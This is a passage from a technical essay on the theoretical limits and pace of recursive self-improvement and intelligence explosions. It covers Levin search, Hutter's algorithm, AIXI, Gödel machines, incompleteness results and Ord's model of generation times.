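The third step also fails when the upper limit is high. Each doubling of the chain's speed relative to Levin search uses up one bit of the exponent, so a 400-bit seed has room for 400 doublings. After twenty doublings, a century's worth of thinking takes about 50 minutes. A seed that starts well ahead of Levin search has used some of this room, though the theorem doesn't determine how much. Hutter's definition of an intelligence explosion requires a rapid rise far beyond the human level, and a finite rise can satisfy it.

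### Same complexity, different speed

MacFie (2016), in *Analysis of Algorithms and Partial Algorithms*, gives an extreme example of how misleading orders of growth can be, comparing a running time of n^100 with one of (1 + e^(−10^10))^n. The first is polynomial and the second exponential, so theorists rank the first as better. But on an instance of size 2, the first takes about 10^30 steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The second takes close to one step for every n that could ever occur.

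MacFie instead scores an algorithm by its expected reward on inputs that actually arise, with the reward shrinking over time. If the reward decays as e^(−λc), where c is the number of steps and λ sets the rate of decay, an algorithm that takes 1/λ steps scores 0.37, and one that is ten times slower scores 0.00005. The two have the same order of growth, but the slower one is almost worthless to its user.

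The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that a human and an AI may face the same growth in difficulty and still perform very differently. Careful code, good use of fast memory and specialised chips can together make a program several orders of magnitude faster.

How much this helps depends on the problem. In the same time, a machine that is a thousand times faster can solve instances ten times as large if the problem takes n³ steps, and about 32 times as large if it takes n² steps. But if the problem takes 2^n steps, the instances can be only about ten units larger. Sceptics usually have this last case in mind.

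Gwern replies that the exponential estimates usually apply to exact answers in the worst case, which practical work seldom needs. For the travelling salesman problem, a standard example of a hard problem, people have found optimal tours of up to 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the best possible length. Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that robots wouldn't need to solve such problems perfectly to defeat humanity, only better than humans do.

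Gwern is arguing against the novelist Ramez Naam, whose argument is easy to confuse with the constant-factor argument. Naam made it in two guest posts for the writer Charlie Stross. *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014) recommends both posts before disagreeing with them. Naam says that most interesting problems become disproportionately harder as they grow, and that designing a mind is probably one of them. If the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence to be created, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

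Naam's argument is about how much work the next improvement takes, and it does not depend on universal solvers. The constant-factor argument is about the total distance between a self-improving system and Levin search. A system could have 400 doublings left and still be stuck because each one takes too much work. Improvements could also be easy to make but run out after three.

The 70% figure is inconsistent with Naam's assumptions. If an AI of intelligence 2 designs one of intelligence 1.4, the square root of 2, its successor is 70% as intelligent as itself. But by the same square-root rule, a team of intelligence 1 could design only an AI of intelligence 1, and Naam assumes that the team designed one of intelligence 2.

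His second post has a more consistent starting point, an entity of intelligence 1 that can create one of intelligence 2. If design ability is proportional to intelligence and difficulty still grows with the square of intelligence, the successors reach 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and approach 4. Growth levels off, as Naam says, but only after intelligence has risen almost fourfold. His curves leave out new hardware, and Gwern objects that a capable AI is unlikely to be limited to a fixed amount of computing power.

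A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) considers an even less favourable case. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after time T it reaches roughly T·log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. The post concedes that nobody knows whether designing machines follows this pattern. Hertling compares the question to the Drake equation for the number of extraterrestrial civilisations, which multiplies several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

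### A limit on gains does not set the pace

An upper limit on improvement determines where growth must stop, but how long it takes to get there depends on feedback, meaning how each improvement changes the time the next one takes. The table assumes that the first doubling of ability takes one year.

| Number of doublings | Each takes half as long as the last | Each takes one year | Each takes twice as long as the last |
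|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | just under 2 years | 10 years | 1,023 years |
| 100 | just under 2 years | 100 years | 10^30 years |
| 400 | just under 2 years | 400 years | 10^120 years |

All three systems could have the same limit of 400 doublings. The first would reach it in less than two years, while the third would complete fewer than ten doublings in a thousand years. The theorem about Levin search gives no information about which column applies.

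The first column cannot describe a physical process through all 100 doublings, because the last would take about 5·10^(−23) seconds, roughly the time light takes to cross an atomic nucleus. A more realistic version sets a minimum time for each doubling. The 100 doublings, which raise ability by a factor of 10^30, still take only about two and a quarter years if the minimum is one day, and about ten years if it is one month.

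Two formal models of self-improvement show the same separation between the limit of growth and the time taken to reach it. MacFie describes a procedure in which a theorem prover searches for a proof that another prover has a higher score. When it finds one, the procedure switches to that prover and continues the search. Scores cannot exceed 1, so improvement is bounded. MacFie proves that, for any level that some prover provably exceeds, the scores tend towards that level or higher. However, the proof does not estimate how long this takes, and an individual step may make the system worse. MacFie also leaves open whether any algorithm attains the highest possible score or whether there is always a better one.

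The other model comes from *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018), which defines a restricted class of self-improving systems and simulates them. The simulated systems found the best program in a time that grew with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so squaring that number would just double the time. A search can be this fast only if the candidates follow some pattern, and the simulation does not establish that real programs follow a helpful one. It does show that a system can have a definite best state and still reach it quickly.

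### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky treats the pace of self-improvement as a question of economics. A system that becomes better at thinking can use that improvement to improve itself further, and the pace depends on how much further improvement it gets each time. He illustrates this with the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and k is the average number that result from one neutron. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

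Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its activity doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge only after a delay, and without them k would have been 0.9946. If prompt neutrons alone had produced the same k, activity would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster. Growth thus depends on both the return from each cycle and the cycle's length.

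Yudkowsky uses k as a metaphor for the return on reinvested intelligence and describes a scenario for each range of values. When k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. One reason to expect this is that many search spaces are exponentially large, so the return on work w may be only log(w). A million units of work would then return about 14, and adding those 14 to the million would raise the next return by about 0.00001. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20%, then 3%, and after a few more rounds nothing.

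If k is slightly above 1, growth resembles that of the world economy, which has long reinvested its discoveries and grown roughly exponentially. AI would gradually raise the growth rate, and the economist Robin Hanson has predicted that the economy's doubling time could fall to between a month and a year. If k is well above 1, a single system could improve itself very quickly by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers.

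Yudkowsky's evidence for the last scenario comes from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though one might expect it to if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the one before. He admits that this greatly oversimplifies the record. He also notes that humans have never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, which an AI could do.

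One difficulty with any such estimate is that returns can diminish on one scale but not on another. Yudkowsky mentions that exponentially more computing gives a chess program only a linear rise in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But the Elo rating is logarithmic, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The underlying odds of beating a given opponent rise exponentially with the same increase in computing.

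### Generation time and kinds of ceiling

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, published this paper in August 2026 to work out which conditions lead to the most explosive growth. Many recent models use the equation dA/dt = k·A^r, where A is a measure of AI capability and k is a constant. If r is 1, A grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time, which Ord calls singular growth.

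In several of these models A is the efficiency of AI software, so constant-factor speedups drive the growth. If AI systems do the research, the amount of research labour is the available computing C multiplied by A, and software that is twice as efficient supplies twice the labour on the same chips. The standard economic model of research then gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β),

where δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and reflects the waste when many researchers work at once, while β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With C fixed, growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β. Ord notes that the result is really an explosion of labour, since the systems become cheaper to run but no more intelligent.

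Ord's main objection to such equations is that they treat feedback as continuous. In practice, building a better AI and using it to build the next takes time, and Ord calls the duration of one such loop the generation time. If every loop takes the same time, only finitely many can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite. For example, the equation dA/dt = A² makes A infinite at a finite date. If A instead rises by A² once per loop of fixed length, it grows as an exponential of an exponential but never becomes infinite.

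Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if the loops' durations T_n have a finite sum and the amounts ΔA_n that they add to A have an infinite sum. So if the loops shorten as 1/n, growth is never singular, even if every loop multiplies A by 2^A, because the sum of 1/n is infinite. If they shorten as 1/n^1.01, growth is singular even if the nth loop adds only 1/n. Whether growth is singular therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the loops shorten.

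Ord takes a simple example from Solomonoff. If AI researchers are responsible for improving computers, each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next. Doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on would all be complete within four years. The first column of the table above shows this case, except that its first doubling takes one year instead of two.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops, such as developing a successor to the current chip-printing method, take decades. Training a new model from scratch takes months. An AI can redesign the software wrapped around it in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so these gains would soon run out. Ord finds it plausible that human researchers would produce exponential growth at first, and that growth would then speed up as automation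 shortened the loops. Once the loops could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off near a ceiling.

Ord describes several possible ceilings on self-improvement. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems. The best possible use of the available matter and energy sets a lower ceiling, because the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. The best possible silicon chip or neural network may fall well short of that. Training data may lack whole kinds of knowledge, and the first AI in the chain may have flaws that stop it before any of these limits apply. The constant-factor argument gives a different kind of limit, defined relative to Levin search on a fixed machine. For a realistic seed, that limit is so far away that one of Ord's ceilings would almost certainly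 stop growth first.

A ceiling has almost no effect on growth until the system comes close to it. Ord models growth toward a ceiling K with the logistic equation dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. While A is below 1% of K, growth is within 1% of what it would be with no ceiling. If K were 10^120 times the starting level, A would double about 399 times before reaching the ceiling, and the ceiling would slow the first 392 of those doublings by less than 1%.

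Whether a ceiling exists can also depend on the measure. If an AI becomes perfectly reliable at some kind of task, its success rate reaches its maximum of 100%, while the average time between its failures becomes infinite. Ord concludes that a measure can go to infinity without indicating unlimited intelligence, because the system may still lack abilities that the measure does not cover.

Ord's distinction between singular and non-singular growth has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality, because both concern infinite ranges. He acknowledges this and compares it with the analysis of running times, whose categories would also disappear if inputs could be no larger than the observable universe. Nobody can tell from returns over a limited period whether growth is heading for infinity, since later returns could always offset earlier ones. Ord recommends that governments consider requiring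 AI companies to report their generation times.

He also warns that progress can be dangerous without being singular or even faster than exponential. If self-improvement only made AI research ten times faster and left the shape of the curve unchanged, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

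## Whether an optimal solver needs to rewrite itself

Even if self-improvement can bring large gains, a system might be able to get them without changing its own code. A universal solver already runs every improved version that a self-improving system could turn itself into, so it seems to need only more computing time. On this view, a programmer could write the solver once and put all further effort into hardware.

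The argument that self-rewriting is redundant is partly correct. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) models an agent that can revise its solvers, stored data, evaluator and even the procedure that makes the revisions. Lu proves that such revisions never enlarge the set of yes-or-no questions the agent can settle, unless it also gains a new source of answers. But that set includes every question that some program eventually settles, with no limit on time or memory, and Lu adds that the result does not limit the rate of self-improvement. The redundancy argument therefore depends on how much more computing time a fixed solver needs than one that rewrites itself.

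### AIXI(t,l), the best case for a fixed solver

Levin search works only for problems whose answers can be checked, and Hutter's algorithm needs a specification of the right answer. AIXI(t,l), Hutter's computable substitute for AIXI, needs neither. It is an agent that acts in an unknown environment and receives a reward after each action. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and need at most t computing steps to choose each action.

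Before it acts, AIXI(t,l) examines all proofs of up to L bits to find programs that print an estimate of future reward with each action. It keeps a program only if one of these proofs shows that its estimates are never too high, whatever happens. Without this condition, a useless program could determine the agent's actions by printing enormous estimates. Then, at every step, the agent runs all the programs it has kept and takes the action with the highest estimate.

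Like Levin search, AIXI(t,l) can run programs that rewrite themselves. If one of these programs becomes highly capable after a thousand hours, AIXI(t,l) will already be running it and will carry out its actions once that program's estimates are the highest. So within the limits t, l and L, AIXI(t,l) would gain only speed by turning into that program.

The speed difference is very large. Schmidhuber gives the setup time as O(L·2^L) and the time to choose each action after that as O(t·2^l), since up to about 2^l programs may each run for t steps. If L is 1,000 bits, the setup takes about 10^304 steps. If l is 100 bits, or about 13 characters, and t is a billion steps, a machine that does a billion steps a second may need 10^30 seconds to choose a single action.

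### An agent with one life

Schmidhuber replies to the redundancy argument that the proof searchers in Hutter's algorithm and AIXI(t,l) are hard-wired, so nothing the solvers discover can improve them. They will suffer for ever from the slowdowns of far more than 10^1000 that asymptotic optimality ignores. He therefore measures success by a utility function that counts real time:

u = expected value of r(now) + r(now + 1) + ... + r(T),

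where r is the reward at each time step and T is the last step of the agent's life. Every step without a reward is a lost opportunity, whatever the reason for the delay. A machine that does a billion steps a second for 100 years performs about 3·10^18 steps. In that time, AIXI(t,l) can finish its setup only if L is at most about 55 bits, or seven characters. With a larger L it dies before its first action.

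Only some of these overheads recur forever. The factor 2^l applies to AIXI(t,l) at every step, and Levin search's multiplier applies to every new problem. The setup of AIXI(t,l) happens only once, as does the search behind the additive constant c_p in Hutter's algorithm if the solver remembers its proofs. These one-off overheads would hardly matter over an infinite lifetime, but no physical agent runs long enough for them to become negligible.

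Schmidhuber's example is an agent that earns the highest possible reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. Suppose it starts as AIXI(t,l), in its setup phase, and a short proof from simple axioms about its surroundings shows that it should break off the setup and start pressing. AIXI(t,l) cannot act on such a proof. The program that presses the lever may well be among those it will run later, so in the sense of the redundancy argument it already has the improvement. However, with L at 1,000 bits, it would first press the lever only after 10^304 steps.

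A defender of fixed solvers could answer that this is bad design. AIXI(t,l) could press the lever during its setup, much as Hutter's algorithm runs the known program p* while it searches for a faster one. Some of the advantage comes from the axioms, since Schmidhuber says the proof is especially easy if they contain knowledge that AIXI(t,l) lacks. A fixed program with the same knowledge would do equally well. But its designer would have to foresee every such situation, whereas a system that can rewrite itself could correct itself when one arose.

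Trial and error, as in Levin search, is unsuitable for finding such corrections because it works only if a failed trial uses up nothing but computing time. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that needs a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots. It dies when its tank is empty, when it falls off a cliff or after 100 years, and its reward is proportional to how long it lives. The value of a behaviour is the total reward it brings, which is known only when the robot dies, and the robot can't then go back to the start with a full tank and try something else.

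Instead of testing two strategies, the robot can look for a proof that one has a higher expected reward than the other. Checking such a proof takes little time, even if the strategies would run for decades, and a failed search for one does the robot no harm. Because proofs can be checked, the robot can use Levin search to find them.

### How a Gödel machine works

The Gödel machine combines this kind of proof search with the ability to change any part of its own program. Its initial program has two parts that share the computing time. One is an initial policy for dealing with the surroundings, which can be any existing method, including AIXI(t,l). The other is a proof searcher with a set of axioms. The axioms cover:

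- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the rewards, the cost of each instruction and the utility function;
- whatever the designers assume about the surroundings, for example a set of possible probability distributions;
- ordinary arithmetic, logic and probability theory;
- the machine's complete initial program, including the proof searcher and these axioms.

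The last item is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

The searcher runs programs called proof techniques, which build proofs with a few special instructions. These instructions can add an axiom, apply an inference rule to earlier lines or delete a line to save memory. Another instruction records the current contents of part of memory as a theorem, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. A proof technique can change a proof only through these instructions, so it cannot insert an invalid step.

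A proof technique can also write a program called switchprog, which is a proposed rewrite of the machine. The machine carries it out only after a proof that ends in a target theorem:

u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 0).

Switchbit is a bit in the machine's memory. If it is 1, switchprog takes control. If it is 0, the machine carries on as before, including its search for other rewrites. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the theorem and switching take time. If the check finishes early enough, the machine sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and starts switchprog, which may overwrite everything except a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock and the inputs. It can replace the policy, the proof searcher, the axioms and even the utility function, though a new utility function must be provably better by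 the standards of the old one.

The proof only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. For example, Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the moment it takes to install the change. The machine could also rewrite itself to spend ten years of a 100-year life building faster hardware. If all the reward comes from a simple repeated action, such as pressing a lever, the machine may delete its proof searcher, because searching for proofs takes time away from pressing the lever.

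### What the Global Optimality Theorem covers

Schmidhuber's main result, the Global Optimality Theorem, holds for any utility function that can be written in the formal language, provided the axioms are consistent. Under the theorem, if the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, then starting the program that performs the rewrite (the switchprog) has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one.

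The proof is short because the target theorem already compares rewriting now with waiting. With switchbit at 0, the machine continues to search, so the right-hand side includes the benefit of every better rewrite the search would find later, as well as the utility lost by waiting for it. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false and sound axioms could not prove it. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, uses the same reasoning to explain why a rewrite can't lead to destructive later ones. The utility covers the rest of the machine's life, including any changes the new program makes to itself.

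"Globally optimal" therefore means better than waiting, which is much weaker than best possible. Suppose the searcher finds a rewrite that doubles the machine's reward, but would need another 10^300 steps to find one that multiplies the reward by a thousand. The machine is right to accept the first rewrite. With a different initial searcher, it might have found the better rewrite first, and that choice would also have been optimal under the theorem.

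The theorem's guarantee also holds only relative to the utility function and the axioms. A machine with a badly chosen utility function will become better at pursuing the wrong goal. Consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. If one of them states that a lever never jams, the machine may correctly derive a rewrite, carry it out, and be ruined by it when the lever jams. The theorem does not imply that the machine will ever find a rewrite. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* transfers the guarantee to a self-improvement scheme for language models, but again only for changes made after a certified proof.

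In a relaxed version of the target theorem, ≥ replaces >, so the machine rewrites itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse.

### The search for the first proof

The initial searcher applies Levin search to proof techniques. A prior P gives each technique w a probability P(w). If the language has K instructions, for example, a technique of l(w) instructions can have the probability K^(-l(w)). The searcher works in rounds, each twice as long as the last. In each round it gives every technique a fraction P(w) of the time, and after each run it undoes the technique's changes to the temporary memory. Schmidhuber calls the method near-bias-optimal, because no technique receives much more than its prior probability times the total search time.

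The bound follows as it does for Levin search, with P(w) in place of 2^(-l(p)). If some technique w needs at most f(k) steps to produce a proof of difficulty k, its share of the time covers them once the total reaches f(k)/P(w), and working in rounds adds a factor of at most four. The total is therefore below

4·f(k)/P(w),

apart from the time for undoing changes. This is O(f(k)), because 1/P(w) does not depend on k.

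Searching for techniques can be much quicker than Hutter's algorithm, which searches through the proofs themselves in order of length. Take a language with 32 instructions and a technique of 40 instructions that prints a proof of 10,000 bits in 10,000 steps. Hutter's algorithm would have to check about 10^3010 candidate proofs. For the technique, 1/P(w) is 32^40, or about 10^60, and the whole search takes at most about 10^65 steps. Even at 10^40 steps a second, that many steps would take longer than the age of the universe, so the search is still far beyond any physical computer.

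So the constants that the Gödel machine was supposed to remove come back in the search for its first useful proof. Schmidhuber (2011) concedes this in *POWERPLAY* when he explains why people do not use universal solvers for everything. He says most real problems are so small that the constant slowdowns, "potentially relevant at least before the first self-rewrite", may make the methods infeasible. A machine whose life ends before that rewrite only runs its initial policy, and runs it more slowly because the proof searcher takes part of the computing time. Schmidhuber also suggests using Hutter's algorithm as the initial policy, which makes the machine asymptotically optimal from the beginning but adds more huge constants.

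Rewriting itself can still change which part of a solver's computation a constant factor multiplies. Suppose, for illustration, that a program solves a problem in 10^12 steps, which takes 17 minutes at a billion steps a second, and that it has a prior probability of one in a million. Levin search gives the program a millionth of its time and may need 32 years. Now suppose that a proof technique with the same prior probability can prove in 1,000 steps that switching to this program is worthwhile. A Gödel machine finds the proof within seconds, gives the program all its time and finishes in under 20 minutes, because the factor of a million multiplies only the length of the proof search.

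Hutter's algorithm already makes a switch of this kind when it moves from p* to a faster program. It cannot change the searches that run alongside that program, the shares of time they receive or the way it evaluates time bounds. The table compares the overheads.

| Solver | How it selects a program | Cost before it benefits | Recurring cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | Runs it and checks the answer | None | A factor of up to 2^(l(p)) on every problem |
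| Hutter's algorithm | Needs a proof of correctness and speed | c_p, once | A factor of 5, plus d_p times the cost of computing the time bound |
| AIXI(t,l) | Needs a proof that its reward estimates are never too high | About L·2^L, once | About t·2^l at every step |
| Gödel machine | Needs a proof that switching raises utility | Up to 4·f(k)/P(w) for a proof | Whatever the current program costs |

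P(w) matters most, and the designers influence it through their choice of axioms and language. In the example with 32 instructions, an extra axiom that shortens the technique by ten instructions makes the search about 10^15 times faster. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber reported that no practical Gödel machine existed and thought that one would probably need a careful choice of axioms and initial proof searcher. A machine could improve the prior over its proof techniques by itself, but only after finding a first useful proof.

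Schmidhuber also responded to the objection that automated theorem proving is too hard, pointing to important results that depend heavily on it, such as the four-colour theorem. AI systems have since proved harder theorems, including the 2026 results on linear programming described above. Those theorems have exact statements, but a proof about an AI's future reward needs axioms that describe its surroundings.

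### Rewrites that no proof supports

A Gödel machine ignores any improvement that it cannot prove useful, and some improvements have no such proof. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, has true statements that it cannot prove.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show the difficulty with a concrete program. A checker V reads the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and always stops with a decision to accept or reject q. A program scores 1 if it prints 1 on the input 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose p scores 0. The replacement q runs V on the pair (p, q), then prints 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that a program can refer to its own text in this way.

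If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and V has accepted a useless change. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and V has rejected a real improvement. So no checker that always stops can accept all the improvements and nothing else. Moser and colleagues prove that letting the checker make random choices does not help, even if it may be wrong a third of the time.

A Gödel machine that spends a limited time on each proposal is a checker of this kind. If its axioms are true, it never accepts a useless change, so it must reject infinitely many real improvements. If it rejected only finitely many, a checker that also accepted those exceptions would be the perfect checker that the theorem rules out.

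Schmidhuber replies that the machine can still use every provably good speed-up of any part of its software, which earlier solvers could not do. He adds that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, while a Gödel machine will encounter only a limited number of events in its life. He also points out that usually nobody knows in advance whether a given solver has a provable improvement. Researchers normally have to find out, but the machine can do this work itself.

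The reply about limited lives is correct but incomplete. If the hardware and surroundings are deterministic and fully known, and T is finite, both sides of the target theorem can be found by finite computations, so neither is undecidable. But computing time then becomes the obstacle again, because the most direct proof simulates the rest of the machine's lifetime twice, which takes longer than the time remaining.

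Moser and colleagues also show that limiting evaluation restores the guarantees. If the checker runs each of finitely many candidates for a fixed time, it can find one that improves the score within that time whenever such a candidate exists. However, they construct a chain of updates in which this time-limited score rises at every step while the true score falls. A Gödel machine's utility function covers its whole remaining lifetime, so it avoids this problem if it can find the proofs.

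Schmidhuber also argues that if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness, humans cannot do much either. This is less convincing, because people adopt many improvements based on tests and experience. He handles real-world uncertainty by including probability theory in the axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the machine's proofs therefore concern expected utility, and that agents based on proof must assume a prior over possible environments. Such a proof can justify a rewrite whose outcome is uncertain, but it still has to be found. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) consider finding one difficult for learning systems that people evaluate from noisy observations, so they replace the proof with statistical evidence.

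### Why the axioms cannot certify Hutter's algorithm

Switching to Hutter's algorithm is itself a rewrite, and the formal system that the algorithm searches cannot prove the algorithm correct. Hutter credits this point to van Emde Boas, and it follows from what an inconsistent system would do to the algorithm.

If the formal system S were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including the false one that some program that immediately prints 0 always agrees with p*. Hutter's algorithm would eventually find this proof and switch to that program. It would then print a wrong answer on any input for which the right answer is not 0 and p* takes longer to run than the algorithm takes to find the proof and switch. Hence, if p* has such inputs, the algorithm can be correct on every input only if S is consistent. S can express this reasoning, so a proof in S that the algorithm is correct would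 lead to a proof in S that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S has no such proof unless it is inconsistent.

Hutter's proof of correctness works outside S and assumes that S is sound. Suppose a Gödel machine uses the axioms of S, runs p* as its policy and receives its reward for correct answers. A mathematician who trusts S can see that Hutter's algorithm would always give the same answers as p*, but the machine cannot prove this, so it cannot justify switching to Hutter's algorithm in this way. Its designers could add the consistency of S as an axiom, which the machine could not derive because it does not follow from the axioms of S. The machine could then certify the version of Hutter's algorithm that searches S, but not the version that searches the enlarged system.

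The restriction applies to proofs about all inputs at once. Schmidhuber stresses that a Gödel machine has to prove only what matters for its own utility, and S can prove what Hutter's algorithm prints on any single input by following the computation step by step. But such a proof is at least as long as the computation, so it comes too late to help the machine decide whether to switch.

A similar problem arises when a machine tries to replace its proof searcher with a better one. Finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and to show this in general the machine would have to prove that whatever its axioms prove is true. Löb's theorem prevents this, since a consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it already proves. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine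 considering a change to its source code cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change. Some speed-ups avoid the problem. If a faster searcher just leaves more time for the policy, the machine can prove the benefit without relying on any future proof.

According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, when each agent in a chain has to prove that creating its successor will achieve a given goal, each agent must use a weaker logical theory than the one before, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes two ways around this, both endless chains in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. Another way is to let the successor prove theorems but not act on them, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The machine would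 then have a fixed component again, like the hard-wired solvers it was meant to replace.

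## Whether a maximum of intelligence rules out an explosion

Unlike the theorems about Levin search and Hutter's algorithm, which concern speed, the claim that intelligence has a maximum concerns how good an agent's decisions are, regardless of how long they take. The claim depends on a formal measure of intelligence, Υ, and on AIXI, the agent that scores highest on it.

### The measure and its highest scorer

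Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments. To make this exact, they have the agent and an environment take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward and the agent replying with an action. An environment is any computable rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward based on everything that has happened so far, and its total reward can never exceed 1. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

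There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. An agent π has the score

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(-K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each further bit halves an environment's weight, just as it halves a program's share of the time in Levin search. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

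Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it does well in one environment of small weight and badly almost everywhere else. An agent that just keeps a table of which actions have worked best after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

An agent's Υ is its expected total reward when an environment is drawn at random, with probability equal to its weight, and the agent isn't told which one was drawn. If the weights add up to less than 1, the remaining probability yields no reward. AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes this expected reward. After each observation it recalculates how probable every environment is, considers all possible continuations and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI therefore scores highest by definition. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that Υ grew out of an ordering of agents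 that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

AIXI has the best average performance, but other agents can beat it in particular environments. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player keeps the note after a "Yes" and loses it after a "No", but a "Yes" in the 13th round gets the player shot. An intelligent player will have learned the pattern by then and will die, while an unintelligent one may survive by luck.

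The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Two programs that always choose the same actions therefore have the same Υ, even if one is a billion times faster. AIXI and K are both incomputable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe Υ as a continuous scale from the simplest reactive agents to optimal ones, but say that nobody can apply it directly to real agents.

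### Hutter's argument and his test cases

In his 2012 paper, Hutter considers whether the existence of AIXI rules out an intelligence explosion. He writes that "at face value" it would, but he then questions this and leaves the matter open. The argument that it would needs three premises.

1. Υ measures intelligence.
2. No agent has a higher Υ than AIXI.
3. An intelligence explosion would need intelligence to rise without limit.

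The second premise is true by construction. The third conflicts with Hutter's definition of an explosion, which a finite rise can satisfy. He uses a separate term, intelligence singularity, for infinite intelligence in finite time. An essay by the philosopher David Chalmers prompted Hutter's paper. In *The Singularity*, a later reply to commentators, Chalmers likewise requires only a rapid rise to far above human levels. A maximum rules out an infinite score on Υ, but it rules out an explosion only if humans are already close to that maximum.

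Hutter tests the argument on small worlds where nobody disputes what intelligence means. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, several strategies never lose, and a program can easily learn one by playing against itself. No one can play better than that, so faster computers could not cause an intelligence explosion there.

Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but the search would take any existing computer far too long. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, though probably not for a perfect Go player. Programs can therefore keep getting closer to the maximum without reaching it. He doubts that this progress would count as an explosion, partly because it consists of faster algorithms and he does not equate speed with intelligence.

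AIXI resembles perfect chess in this respect. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no computable agent can equal AIXI's score, but that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to it. The paper's version of Υ discounts later rewards, so an agent can copy AIXI's first k actions from a table and then do anything. A large enough k makes the loss as small as desired. But nobody can compute the table's entries, and the table would be enormous. If the agent receives one of two signals at each step, there are 2^k possible sequences of k signals. For k = 400, that is more than the 10^120 operations Lloyd estimated for the whole universe.

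Hutter then compares two scales of intelligence. Suppose the best possible chess program has intelligence I = 1, and at each time t before 1 the best available program has intelligence t. On this scale, intelligence rises steadily toward 1 without an explosion. On the scale 1/(1−I), the same programs have intelligence 1/(1−t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible, because the best program at time t + 0.001 seems only slightly more intelligent than the best one at time t.

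Both scales rank the programs in the same order, and neither is right for every purpose. Suppose I is the share of games that a program does not lose. Then 1/(1−I) is the average number of games per loss. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 is a rise of 0.009 on the first scale and a tenfold rise on the second, and a user who must avoid losses would care about the second. So neither a bounded score nor an unbounded version of it settles whether an explosion is possible.

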